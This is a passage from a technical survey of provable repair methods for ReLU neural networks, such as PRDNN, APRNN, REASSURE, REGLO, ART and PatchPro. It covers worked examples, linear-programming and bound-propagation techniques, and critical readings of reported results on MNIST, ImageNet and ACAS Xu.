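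At x = 0.75, for example, the output stays at −0.75 as w rises from 1 to 4/3. Above 4/3, the second ReLU is active and the output rises with w. A solver has to consider both cases. If 100 ReLUs follow the changed weights and the repair set has 100 inputs, there are up to 2^10,000 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Even when only one layer may change, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. If several layers may change, the equations also contain products of unknowns.

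Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, tried to solve for the weights directly with a general-purpose logic solver. Their method could handle networks with up to a few hundred parameters, but even the smaller digit classifiers in this field have tens of thousands. They were, however, aiming for local robustness, which is harder than correcting a list of inputs.

### Using a verifier to search for weights

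Goldberger and colleagues found a way to use existing verifiers to repair hidden layers. They built a second network whose inputs are the weight changes in one layer. The listed input is fixed, so the layers before that one produce constants, and the layers after it are unchanged. The verifier then searches for weight changes between −δ and δ that give the listed input the correct class. It either returns a repair or shows that no repair of that layer exists within δ. Repeating the search with different values of δ narrows down the smallest possible change.

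The second network needs a copy of the remaining layers for each listed input. Verification time can grow exponentially with network size, so the method soon becomes too slow as inputs are added.

Goldberger and colleagues also tried to repair an ACAS Xu network by alternating between repair and a search for counterexamples. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that this method repaired only three points in a few days, while their own method handled over 150,000 points on the same network in under thirty seconds. Goldberger and colleagues say they stopped the run after several days, while the verifier was checking the third repaired network against the whole safety rule. The comparison is somewhat unfair because at least some of that time went into verifying a five-dimensional region, while Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired only two-dimensional slices of it.

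### The decoupled network

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the combinations by separating the two effects of a weight. Their tool, PRDNN, makes two copies of the network, called channels. The activation channel never changes and determines which ReLUs are active for each input. The value channel computes the output, but each of its ReLUs takes the on or off state of its counterpart in the activation channel. Before the repair, the two channels are identical, so this decoupled network gives the same outputs as the original.

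The repair changes one layer of the value channel. Since this cannot switch any ReLU on or off, the borders stay where they were, and the output at any given input is linear in the change. PRDNN then works as follows:

1. Run each listed input through the network and compute how its output depends on every weight in the chosen layer.
2. Write the requirement at each input as linear inequalities in the weight changes.
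3. Give the inequalities to a linear-programming solver, which minimizes either the largest change or the sum of changes.
4. Add the solution to the value channel, or report that there is none.

In the small network above, suppose the output should lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. It is −0.5 and −1 before the repair. Let u be the change in the weight inside the first ReLU, v the change in w, and b the change in the constant −1. In the decoupled network,

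N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5u

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5u + 1.5v + b

The sum of changes is smallest at u = 0.6, v ≈ 1.133 and b = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. The same weights would fail in an ordinary network because the second ReLU would already be active at x = 0.5 and would raise the output to about −0.73.

Keeping the borders fixed can make the repaired function jump at them, even though the original function was continuous. In this example, the output is about −1.6 just below x = 1 and about −0.47 just above it. A tiny change to an input near such a border can then shift the output sharply. This may be one reason digit networks repaired with PRDNN did so badly under fresh attacks, although repairing the output layer would not cause such jumps.

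PRDNN's pointwise repair works with smooth activation functions such as tanh as well as with ReLU. For a smooth function, each unit in the value channel uses the tangent line at the point given by the activation channel, so the output is still linear in the weight change.

### Keeping an ordinary network

A decoupled network needs special code to run, and it takes up to twice the storage unless the software keeps an extra copy of only the changed layer. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas et al., 2023) introduced APRNN, which returns a network with the same structure as the original.

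APRNN allows the borders to move but adds inequalities that keep each ReLU in a chosen state, active or inactive, at every listed input. While these inequalities hold, the output is linear in the weights of one layer together with the constants of that layer and all later ones, so a linear program can again find the repair. In the example above, raising w by 0.733 and adding a constant of −0.3 to the output meets both requirements. The second ReLU stays inactive at x = 0.5, the function remains continuous, and the sizes of the changes add up to 1.03 instead of 1.73. PRDNN could not find this repair because the repair changes two layers.

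With this extra freedom, APRNN can find repairs in some cases where PRDNN reports that none exists. Suppose three inputs lie in the same linear region, at 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and the output should be at most 0.4 at the first, at least 0.5 at the second and at most 0.5 at the third. On a straight line, the middle value is the average of the other two, so it can be at most 0.45. PRDNN cannot move the region's borders, so it reports failure. Tao and colleagues found a repair with APRNN by choosing ReLU states that put the inputs in different regions. PRDNN's failure report therefore proves only that no change to one layer with fixed borders works. APRNN may also miss a repair if the user chooses the wrong states.

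Like PRDNN, APRNN can overfit to the listed inputs. Tao and colleagues describe a one-input network whose output should lie between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. They listed only the two endpoints for repair. The repaired network gave 0.35 and 0.4 there, but at x = 2 its output rose from 0.5 to 0.532, further above the limit.

They also compared the two tools on three MNIST networks, with 100 foggy digits as the repair set. The first number in each network's name is the number of layers and the second is their width. "Fog gain" is the increase in accuracy, in percentage points, on 9,000 other foggy digits.

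| Network | APRNN: fog gain | APRNN: drawdown | APRNN: time | PRDNN: fog gain | PRDNN: drawdown | PRDNN: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 31.5 | 1.3 | 5 s | 23.3 | 2.1 | 187 s |
| 9 × 100 | 19.1 | 2.7 | 92 s | 9.2 | 9.6 | 11 s |
| 9 × 200 | 24.7 | 1.4 | 372 s | 6.6 | 3.9 | 15 s |

Both tools corrected all 100 listed digits on every network. APRNN generalized better and lost less accuracy, but Tao and colleagues used their own version of PRDNN, and on two of the three networks they repaired different layers with the two tools. Even the best repair left about half of the other foggy digits wrong, because accuracy on them had started below 20 percent.

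Tao and colleagues also tested a lookup table that stores the 100 foggy digits with their correct answers and overrides the network whenever one of them appears. It took less than a second to build and had perfect efficacy, no drawdown and no generalization. A pointwise guarantee alone is therefore not evidence that a repair is more useful than a stored list of answers.

### What the solver offers and what it costs

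The solver needs no step size or stopping rule. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's fog experiment, with 50 lines from clear to foggy digits and a step size of 0.05, gradient descent ran for almost half an hour and ended with accuracy close to random guessing. With a step size of 0.01, it finished in 0.8 seconds. The solver avoids this kind of failure, but the user still has to choose a layer, a margin and a measure of size. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, changing early layers sometimes reduced accuracy far more than changing later ones.

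If the solver finds a solution, every listed input will satisfy its inequalities, assuming the software is correct. If it finds none, the user can rule out that layer and try another, whereas a failed run of gradient descent would not rule the layer out.

The guarantee did not lead to better generalization than well-tuned gradient descent. With 100 lines in the fog experiment, the results were:

| Method | Fog gain | Drawdown | Time |
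|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, second layer | 42.9 | 2.4 | 10 min 56 s |
| Solver, third layer | 46.0 | 5.9 | 18 s |
| Gradient descent, step size 0.05 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 3 s |
| Gradient descent, step size 0.01 | 60.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 s |

Gradient descent with the smaller step size corrected the most new foggy digits and was the fastest. But with only ten lines, the solver generalized better, gaining 30.7 or 32.1 points on foggy digits, depending on the layer, compared with 27.5 for gradient descent with the smaller step size and 4.2 with the larger. An engineer with few failing examples and no way to tune the settings may therefore benefit more from a solver.

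The two solver times differ because the layers differ in size. The linear program has one unknown for each weight that may change, and the second layer has about ten times as many weights as the third. Solving the linear program took almost all of the 11 minutes for the second layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not try the first layer, which is even larger because it reads all 784 pixels.

The solver can run out of memory before it runs out of time, because each inequality needs a coefficient for every weight in the layer. With 50 photographs and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there are 49,950 inequalities. For a layer with a million weights, storing every coefficient as an eight-byte number would take about 400 GB. More compact encodings can reduce this, but size remains a practical limit. On a machine with 384 GB, PRDNN ran out of memory on two large ImageNet classifiers, ResNet152 and VGG19, with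 repair sets of 50 photographs.

APRNN repaired both classifiers on naturally difficult photographs and on foggy ones, taking between 32 and 61 minutes. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by at most 1.33 points. When Tao and colleagues tested the repairs on versions of the foggy photographs with lighter or heavier fog, accuracy rose by 19 points for ResNet152 and 23 for VGG19.

Other researchers have extended this kind of repair to more layers and newer designs. In *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, Refaeli and Katz (2021) look for minimal changes that span several layers. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur repair transformers that classify images, again with a guarantee that covers the images in the repair set.

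## Extending the guarantee to a region by checking corners and linear pieces

A solver needs a finite list of inequalities, but a perturbation ball contains infinitely many inputs. A ReLU network computes a single linear function on each linear region, so a linear requirement that holds at the corners of a region also holds everywhere inside it. A region-wise repair can therefore use the same linear program as a pointwise one, as long as the list covers the corners of every linear region being repaired.

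### Why corners are enough

Every input x in a bounded linear region is a weighted average of the region's corners v₁, …, vₖ. The weights λ₁, …, λₖ are nonnegative and add up to 1. Because the network is linear there, its output is the same weighted average of the outputs at the corners:

N(x) = λ₁N(v₁) + … + λₖN(vₖ)

If the correct class beats every other class by at least m at each corner, it does so at x too.

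This argument fails for rules that accept either of two advisories. Suppose a network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, and advisories A and B are acceptable but C is not. At one corner the scores for A, B and C are 0, 4 and 1, and at another they are 4, 0 and 1. Both corners get an acceptable answer, but halfway between them the scores are 2, 2 and 1, so the network chooses C. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided this problem by requiring one particular advisory at each point. The proof covers a whole linear region only if the required advisory is the same at all its corners.

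The corners must also stay in place when the weights change. They do if the repair changes only the output layer or only the value channel of a decoupled network.

The one-input network from the earlier sections shows the whole procedure. Its linear function changes at −0.25 and 0.25, which splits the ball [−1, 1] into three pieces with corners at −1, −0.25, 0.25 and 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur call such corners key points. Requiring a score of at least 0.1 at each of them gives

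c + 0.75a₂ ≥ 0.1 (at −1)

c ≥ 0.1 (at −0.25 and 0.25)

c + 0.75a₁ ≥ 0.1 (at 1)

The solution that minimizes the largest change is c = 1.343 and a₁ = a₂ = −1.657. The scores at the four key points are then 0.1, 1.343, 1.343 and 0.1, which proves that the network is correct on the whole ball. Many other solutions tied with this one when the repair set contained only x = 1, but the new inequality at −1 rules them out.

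The proof does not extend beyond the ball. At x = 1.1, the score is about −0.066, which is still correct, but no inequality required it to be. With a margin of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same program would raise that score to 0.04, which is wrong.

### Finding the key points

PRDNN cuts the specified region along the borders of the network's linear regions and runs its pointwise repair on the corners of all the pieces, which are called key points. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with the small network −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), whose output should lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at x = 1 splits this interval in two, so the key points are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. The point x = 1 appears twice because a decoupled network's output can jump there, and the requirement must hold on both sides of the jump. The repair with the smallest sum of changes lowers the weight inside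 the first ReLU from 1 to 0.8, which changes the outputs at the key points to −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7.

The number of pieces limits this method. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results suggesting that a network with m ReLUs divides an n-dimensional region into on the order of mⁿ linear pieces. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, that is 90,000 pieces in a plane but 2.4 trillion in the full five-dimensional input space. These figures are rough growth estimates, but they explain why existing tools could compute the pieces of such a network only in one or two dimensions. The two experiments that compare region-wise repair with fine-tuning therefore use lines and planes.

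### Lines from clean to foggy digits

In the first experiment, each repair line joins a clean digit to its foggy version. Ten lines produced 1,730 key points, or about 86 pieces per line. Sotoudeh and Thakur gave gradient descent the same number of points, sampled at random from the lines, so even its smallest repair set was fairly large. Each table cell gives the accuracy gained on unseen foggy digits, then the drawdown on clean digits, both in percentage points.

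| Lines | Key points | Solver, second layer | Solver, third layer | Fine-tuning, step size 0.05 | Fine-tuning, step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,730 | 30.7 / 1.3 | 32.1 / 5.7 | 4.2 / 56.0 | 27.5 / 8.3 |
| 25 | 4,314 | 35.5 / 1.8 | 38.3 / 5.5 | 22.4 / 36.5 | 51.0 / 3.8 |
| 50 | 8,354 | 38.3 / 2.6 | 44.5 / 5.9 | −8.2 / 85.2 | 55.8 / 4.7 |
| 100 | 16,024 | 42.9 / 2.4 | 46.0 / 5.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 60.0 / 3.2 |

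Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that fine-tuning tends to overfit small training sets. The first row fits this claim, since both fine-tuned networks gained less than the solved repairs and lost more accuracy on clean digits. But the better fine-tuning setting trailed the solved repairs by only three to five points, and with 25 lines, which is still a small set, it beat the better solved repair by almost 13 points.

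The solver's repairs overfitted too. After the repair with ten lines, the network was provably correct at every point on those lines but classified only about half of the unseen foggy digits correctly. The gain from repair also grew with the number of lines. Gradient descent with the larger step size did badly with every number of lines and lowered accuracy on clean digits by at least 31 points, which looks more like unstable training than overfitting. The results support the narrower claim that, with very few lines, the solver generalized slightly better than well-tuned gradient descent.

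The cautious variant of fine-tuning changes one layer and stops early, deciding when to stop by checking a quarter of the sampled points. Most of these points probably lie on the same lines as the training points, so the check could hardly detect overfitting to those lines. The variant never gained more than 17.9 points, but this is probably weak evidence against overfitting as the main problem, because early stopping would help only if the check could detect the overfitting.

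Sotoudeh and Thakur also say that fine-tuning generalizes better but has higher drawdown. This is true compared with the second-layer repair. But the better fine-tuning setting had both a higher gain and a lower drawdown than the third-layer repair with 25 or more lines.

Fine-tuning cannot provide the proof, which covers every density of fog on the listed lines. But a line is a very thin region in a 784-dimensional space. Changing a single pixel of a foggy digit normally moves it off the line, and the proof no longer applies.

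### Planes through an aircraft rule

The second experiment used the ACAS Xu network that violates Rule 8. Sotoudeh and Thakur picked ten random planes containing violations and repaired the network on all of them by changing the last layer, the only layer for which a solution existed. They then tested the repaired network on 5,466 violations from other planes and on 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly.

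| | Solver | Fine-tuning, all layers | Cautious variant, either of the last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen violations remaining | 290 | 216 | 0 |
| Correct inputs broken | 0 | 650 | Under 1% |
| Errors on sampled repair points (3 before repair) | 0 | 181 | Between 10 and 50 |
| Time | 21 s | 78 min, then stopped | Under 3 s |

Full fine-tuning corrected slightly more unseen violations than the solver did, but it caused enough damage elsewhere that the solver's repair is clearly better. The cautious variant is a closer competitor. It corrected every unseen violation with little damage and took less time, but it made more errors on the sampled repair points than the original network had. An engineer who needs a guarantee on those planes would therefore have to reject it, though it might be preferable if the average encounter matters most.

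The solver's guarantee covers infinitely many encounters, but they all lie on ten planes in a five-dimensional space, so an encounter drawn at random from the whole space has zero probability of being one of them. The 290 remaining violations show that the repaired network still breaks Rule 8.

### Patching a single linear region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, leave the original weights alone and add a small patch network. Their tool, REASSURE, repairs the whole linear region around each failing input:

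1. Run the failing input through the network and record which ReLUs are active. Each ReLU contributes one linear inequality, and together these inequalities describe the linear region.
2. Find a linear function p(x) that, when added to the network's output, meets the requirement throughout the region. Among the possible functions, choose one whose largest value on the region, ignoring sign, is as small as possible.
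3. Build a support network g(x) that equals 1 on the region and falls steeply to 0 outside it.
4. Combine the two into a patch and add it to the original output.

For a single region, the patch is

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

where K is at least as large as |p(x)| for every possible input. Inside the region g(x) = 1, so the patch equals p(x). Where g(x) = 0, both ReLUs output 0 and the patch has no effect. The repaired network is still continuous, which a decoupled network may not be.

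A linear region can have exponentially many corners, so listing them all in step 2 would be impractical. Fu and Li use linear-programming duality instead. The solver can prove an upper limit on a linear function by multiplying each of the region's inequalities by a nonnegative number and adding the results. For example, if x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, adding three times the first to the second proves that 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. These multipliers become extra unknowns in the linear program, which the solver can still handle in polynomial time. This is why REASSURE can repair linear regions in the 784-dimensional input space of a digit classifier, while PRDNN's search for key points is limited to two dimensions.

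The drawback is that the patch can leave failures in other linear regions unfixed. In the earlier one-input network, with inputs limited to [−1, 1], the failing input x = 1 lies in the linear region from 0.25 to 1. One smallest patch, p(x) = 0.8(x − 0.25), raises f(1) from −0.5 to 0.1. The failures on the left lie in a different linear region, so f(−1) stays at −0.5. Fu and Li prove that, if g falls steeply enough, the patch changes nothing in linear regions that don't touch the repaired one, so errors there remain along with correct answers.

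The accuracy figures for MNIST suggest that the patches corrected few or no other errors. The failing inputs came from the test set, on which the original network had 98.0 percent accuracy.

| Images repaired | REASSURE | PRDNN | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 96.7% | 67.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 81.9% |

The test set has 10,000 images, so correcting 100 of them adds one percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy rose by that amount after repair with REASSURE, and the smaller repair sets show the same pattern. Apart from the listed images, the number of errors changed by no more than about ten. This is consistent with Chi and colleagues' new attack on a digit network repaired with REASSURE, which succeeded in every repaired ball.

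In Chi and colleagues' ACAS Xu tests, however, REASSURE changed most of the network's other answers, so the repair was far from local. The proof of locality holds only if g falls steeply enough, and Fu and Li leave how steep it must be to future work. Too gentle a slope could explain the result, as could a patch that starts from a hidden layer, which REASSURE also allows. Such a patch is local in that layer's features, and distant inputs can have similar features.

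An engineer could repair a larger region by patching every faulty linear region in it. Fu and Li did this for a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs and 125 ReLUs. The network was supposed to advise "strong right" when another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. They found and patched 87 faulty linear regions. None of the 79 correct linear regions they checked under the mirror-image rule became faulty, and accuracy fell from 97.9 to 97.8 percent. When PRDNN repaired the same 87 regions instead, accuracy was 85.6 percent.

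Each patch added about 66 parameters, so 87 patches added roughly 5,700 to a network that started with about 3,000. A perturbation ball around an image can contain far more than 87 linear regions, and each patch would need more parameters because the input has more dimensions.

### Searching for steep linear regions

Fu, Wang and colleagues, in *REGLO*, look for the faulty linear regions automatically, but for a different rule. Global robustness requires that similar inputs always produce similar outputs:

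‖N(x) − N(x + Δ)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the region and every permitted change Δ

The rule compares two outputs without using a correct class. If the permitted changes affect only a sensitive feature such as age, it becomes a fairness rule.

A large difference between the outputs of two nearby inputs requires a steep slope somewhere between them. Fu and colleagues prove that whenever a pair of inputs breaks the rule, the slope at some point between them exceeds ε divided by the diameter of the set of permitted changes. In a ReLU network the slope is constant on each linear region, so REGLO can search for steep regions instead of pairs of inputs:

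1. Use an optimization solver to find the linear region with the steepest slope.
2. If the slope exceeds the threshold, add the region to a list, exclude it from the search and look for the next one.
3. When the search finds no more steep regions, or the list is full, solve for the smallest change to the last layer's weights that satisfies the rule on every listed region. A verifier supplies bounds on how much the values feeding that layer can change.
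4. Search again, because the new weights may have made other regions steeper.

If the search ends with no steep region left, the rule holds throughout the stated region. Some regions on the list may not have needed repair, because a steep slope does not always produce a violation.

Step 3 always has a solution, since setting all the last layer's weights to zero makes the output constant. A constant output is globally robust even when it is wrong, so global robustness cannot replace a requirement about correct answers. Suppose the one-input network's score may change by at most 0.1 between inputs that are 0.1 apart. The slopes of ±2 break this rule, and the smallest repair changes a₁ and a₂ to −1. This happens to make the whole ball [−1, 1] correct, with scores of 0.25 at both ends. But it also raises the score at x = 1.1, which should be negative, to 0.15.

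Fu and colleagues report that the repaired networks satisfied the rule on three security datasets:

| Dataset | Input features | Accuracy after repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | 7 | 98.2% | 3 s |
| Twitter spam accounts | 15 | 93.1% | 3.5 min |
| Twitter spam links | 25 | 98.6% | 8.7 min |

VGRP, a training method also designed to produce a proof, took more than two hours on two of these datasets and timed out after 24 hours on the third.

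In each of the other experiments, Fu and colleagues repaired only 30 randomly chosen areas, so they had no proof for the whole region. In one experiment, a credit-scoring network's output was supposed to change by at most 0.01 when only the applicant's age changed. After repair, the verifier could guarantee only that the change was at most 0.29. An attack found a pair of inputs whose outputs differed by 0.028, so the network still broke the rule.

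On a traffic-sign classifier, the permitted difference was 0.5. For one class of signs, the attack found differences of up to 0.2, while the verifier proved only that they could not exceed 7.6, so it remains unknown whether the classifier stays within the permitted difference. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that both the search and the verifier require too much computation for large networks, where engineers have to use random sampling instead.

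### The cost of listing a ball's corners

APRNN avoids counting linear regions by moving their borders out of the stated region. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with the one-input network mentioned earlier, whose output should lie between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. A border at x = 2 splits this interval, and repairing only the two ends left the output at x = 2 too high. APRNN first changes the weights so that the border moves to x = 3 and the network is linear on the whole interval. It then repairs the two ends, where the outputs become 0.1 and 0.4. The output at x = 2 lies on the straight line between these two points, so it is 0.2.

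In higher dimensions, APRNN adds inequalities that give each ReLU the same state, active or inactive, at every corner of the stated region. The whole region then lies in a single linear region, however many there were before. The time needed grows polynomially with the number of corners, but the number of corners itself grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners:

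| Inputs allowed to vary | Corners of the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 16 | 65,536 |
| 784 | About 10^236 |

With ten classes, each corner contributes nine inequalities for the correct class, which makes 589,824 for a single ball with 16 free pixels. If the network has 100 ReLUs, fixing their states adds 6.5 million more. Sixteen pixels are about 2 percent of an MNIST image. At 16 dimensions, APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds (over three hours) on average, and its repairs lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Forcing the network to be linear across the whole ball may cause part of that loss, since the weights that achieve this also affect other inputs.

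A ball in which all 784 pixels can vary has too many corners for any computer to store. ProRepair, the method of Ma and colleagues, avoids listing them by bounding the network's output over the whole region at once.

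## Extending the guarantee to a region by bounding the output

A verifier can prove that a network is correct throughout a perturbation ball without listing the ball's corners or linear regions. It computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus another class's score. The bound holds for every input in the ball, so the network is locally robust there if the bound is positive for every other class. The bound depends on the weights, so gradient descent can raise it. Some repair methods train on the bound instead of on the loss at listed inputs, and they have a proof as soon as the bound is positive.

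### Pushing a box through the layers

The simplest way to compute such a bound is interval bound propagation, which gives every number in the network a range. It starts with the ranges of the inputs and works out the ranges in each layer from those in the layer before. Suppose a layer computes zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ and each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. The smallest possible value of zᵢ is then

bᵢ + Σⱼ [ max(Wᵢⱼ, 0)·lⱼ + min(Wᵢⱼ, 0)·uⱼ ]

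because a positive weight contributes least at the low end of the range and a negative weight contributes least at the high end. Swapping l and u gives the largest possible value. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. After the last layer, one more subtraction gives the range of the margin, and its low end is the bound. All this takes only about twice the arithmetic of running the network once, even for a ball in 784 dimensions.

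The bound can be far too low, as the one-input network from the earlier sections shows. The corner-based repair gave it the parameters c = 1.343 and a₁ = a₂ = −1.657, and its lowest score on [−1, 1] is 0.1. On that ball, x − 0.25 lies between −1.25 and 0.75, so the first ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.75. The second ReLU has the same range. The interval bound on the score is therefore

1.343 − 1.657·0.75 − 1.657·0.75 ≈ −1.143

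The network is correct, but this calculation fails to prove it because it assumes that both ReLUs can output 0.75 at once. The first outputs 0.75 only at x = 1, and the second only at x = −1.

Splitting the ball at 0 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is always inactive, so the bound rises to 1.343 − 1.657·0.75 = 0.1. The other half has the same bound by symmetry. Both bounds are positive and the two halves cover the ball, which proves that the repair holds throughout it.

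Linear relaxation is more precise, because it keeps track of how the numbers depend on the input. Ma and colleagues explain it using auto-LiRPA, a widely used verifier. If a ReLU's input z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines enclose its output:

k·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with k between 0 and 1

The verifier replaces each such ReLU with one of these lines and works backwards through the layers until only the input variables remain. In the example, the upper lines for the two ReLUs are 0.375(x + 1) and 0.375(1 − x). They sum to 0.75 at every x, so the bound is 0.1 on the whole ball without any splitting.

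In deeper networks, the gaps between the ReLUs and the lines that approximate them accumulate, and the verifier may still have to split the region into smaller boxes. Smaller boxes give narrower ranges, so more ReLUs are always active or always inactive and need no approximation.

### Gradient descent on the bound

Let L_j(θ) be the lower bound on the margin over class j when the network has weights θ. The violation to minimize is

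V(θ) = Σⱼ max(0, −L_j(θ))

with one such sum for each box if the ball has been split. When V is zero, no input in the ball can be misclassified (apart from exact ties, which a small margin rules out). A loss at listed inputs gives no such assurance, however small it becomes.

In the original one-input network, with c = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = −2, the interval bounds on the two halves of the ball are c + 0.75a₁ and c + 0.75a₂, both equal to −0.5. The gradient of their sum in (a₁, a₂, c) is (0.75, 0.75, 2). A step along this gradient changes a₂, unlike a step along the gradient at x = 1, because the bounds also cover inputs where the second ReLU is active.

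| Quantity raised | Step | c | a₁ and a₂ | New bound | f(1) and f(−1) | f(1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on the two halves | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.85 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | −0.1725 |
| One bound on the whole ball | 0.95 | 1.95 | −1.2875 | 0.019 | 0.984 | 0.856 |

The first row shows the same network that adversarial training reached in two steps, with a new search before the second. Minimizing the bound violation takes one step and no search, and the positive bounds prove the result. Gradient-based repair therefore misses nearby inputs because of its objective, and gradient descent can produce a repair that provably holds across a region when it minimizes the violation of a bound.

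The second row shows the effect of a loose bound. Without splitting, the interval bound starts at −2, although the true lowest score is −0.5. Gradient descent has to raise the scores much further than necessary before the bound turns positive. By then the network also misclassifies x = 1.1, just outside the ball, where the score should be negative.

### Training the whole network on its bound

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to train networks that come with a proof when training ends. It turns the verifier's result into a loss and runs gradient descent on the network's weights. When a box remains unproven, ART cuts it in half along the input dimension where the derivative of the loss times the width of the box is largest. This product is large when a dimension affects the violation strongly and can vary a lot.

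Chi and colleagues used ART to repair the 35 small ACAS Xu aircraft networks that violate Rule 2. It corrected all the listed and held-out violations in about 17 seconds per network. It also changed 5.2 percent of the other answers, fewer than CARE, PRDNN or REASSURE did in the same test.

On MNIST, ART corrected only 6 to 24 percent of the listed adversarial examples in the two fully connected networks, and their ordinary accuracy fell by 86 to 88 points. The remaining accuracy of about 10 percent suggests that these networks gave the same digit for almost every image. On the convolutional network, ART did not finish when given 500 or more examples.

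Chi and colleagues attribute the failure to the high-dimensional input. A likely mechanism is that the 784 input ranges make the bounds very loose, and the easiest way to tighten them is to make the output depend less on the image. A network with a constant output has perfectly tight bounds, but it is correct only around images of one digit.

### One patch for each ball

PatchPro, the tool that Chi and colleagues built, avoids this by leaving the original network unchanged:

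1. Give each listed ball its own patch, a small network that adds its output to the original scores. For MNIST, each patch is a single linear layer that reads the image.
2. Add an indicator that checks whether an incoming image lies in one of the listed balls and switches on that ball's patch.
3. Train each patch by gradient descent on the violation of the combined network over its ball.
4. If the violation is still positive after ten passes, take up to 800 of the worst boxes, halve each one using ART's rule, and train again. Stop after at most 25 rounds.

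If every violation reaches zero, PatchPro returns the network with a proof. Otherwise it returns the network without one.

On MNIST, the patches corrected every listed and held-out example and withstood AutoAttack in every listed ball. This held for three networks, radii up to 0.3, and repair sets of up to 1,000 balls. Ordinary accuracy did not fall. All 784 pixels could vary, far more than corner-based methods can handle. The repairs took between 13 seconds and 21 minutes.

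However, the requirement is easier to meet than it looks from these figures. Each patch is active only inside its own ball, where the correct class is known in advance, so it can succeed by adding a large constant to that class's score. A stored list of balls and their correct classes, much like the lookup table of foggy digits that Tao and colleagues used as a comparison, would give the same guarantee.

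A test on CIFAR-10 supports this reading. When Chi and colleagues trained a single patch for all the balls, it corrected only 8 to 18 percent of the listed examples, while random guessing among the ten classes would correct about 10 percent. Most of the repair seems to come from choosing the right patch, and much less from what any patch has learned about adversarial examples.

The patches also take up storage space. A linear layer from 784 pixels to ten scores has 7,850 parameters, so 1,000 patches have almost eight million. The indicator also needs the 1,000 original images.

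This design is more useful for a safety rule such as Rule 2, whose region is a range of distances and speeds that the system can check directly during flight. A single patch the same size as the original network corrected all the listed and held-out violations in each of the 35 networks. None of the answers on the 5,000 test inputs changed, and the repairs took 21 seconds on average.

### Why PatchPro's defence rate is so high

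The indicator finds no matching ball for most images that a deployed classifier receives. In these cases, PatchPro switches on every patch trained for the class that the original network predicts. For example, if the network classifies an image as a 7, all the patches for 7 become active.

In the tests on unlisted images, PatchPro chose these patches from the clean image before the attack and kept them active for every altered version of that image. If the original network classified the clean image correctly, the patches already favored the right answer when the attack began.

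| Network | Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Defence generalization success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| WRN101-2 | Tiny ImageNet | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| ResNet152 | Tiny ImageNet | 68.2% | 68.2% |

On each network, the share of test images that withstood the attack exactly equaled the network's ordinary accuracy, regardless of the radius or the number of repair examples. This would be expected if the patches locked in the prediction made on the clean image, but surprising if the network had to classify attacked images without that help.

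A deployed system may receive only the attacked image. If an attacker has altered a 7 so that the original network classifies it as a 1, PatchPro switches on the patches for 1 and probably makes the error worse, so the scores for unlisted images don't measure how well PatchPro would defend a classifier in use. This problem doesn't arise inside the listed balls, because the indicator can compare an attacked image with the stored ones. But a new photograph of the same object would rarely be close enough to a stored image to match it.

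Chi and colleagues acknowledge that PatchPro may fail when it chooses patches from a wrong prediction, but reply that a separate method could detect an attacked input by sampling and recover its correct class with high probability. They report no scores with such a detector, so the defence rate does not account for the detector's errors. An attacker could also try to fool both the detector and the classifier. If the detector reliably recovers the correct class, the system could return that class directly, and the patches would add little.

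The repairs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are also not proven. Bounds through a deep network are slow to compute and lose precision from layer to layer, so on these datasets PatchPro computes them only through the last layers. It attacks the original network inside each ball, runs the resulting images through the earlier layers, and records the smallest and largest value of each feature. It then trains the patch on the box that these ranges form. The attacks may miss images whose features fall outside the box, and the bound does not cover those images.

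Chi and colleagues claim in their abstract to achieve provable repair in all cases on several high-dimensional datasets, but among their image datasets this is true only of MNIST. On the others, a successful check of the feature box proves that the last layers are correct on that box, which is weaker than local robustness around the image.

Larger patches did not help. When Chi and colleagues gave each patch three hidden layers of 200 units, the defence rate on unlisted images fell from 88.3 to 60 percent in one ResNet18 setting. They suspect that the extra ReLUs loosened the bounds.

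### Moving features into a safe box

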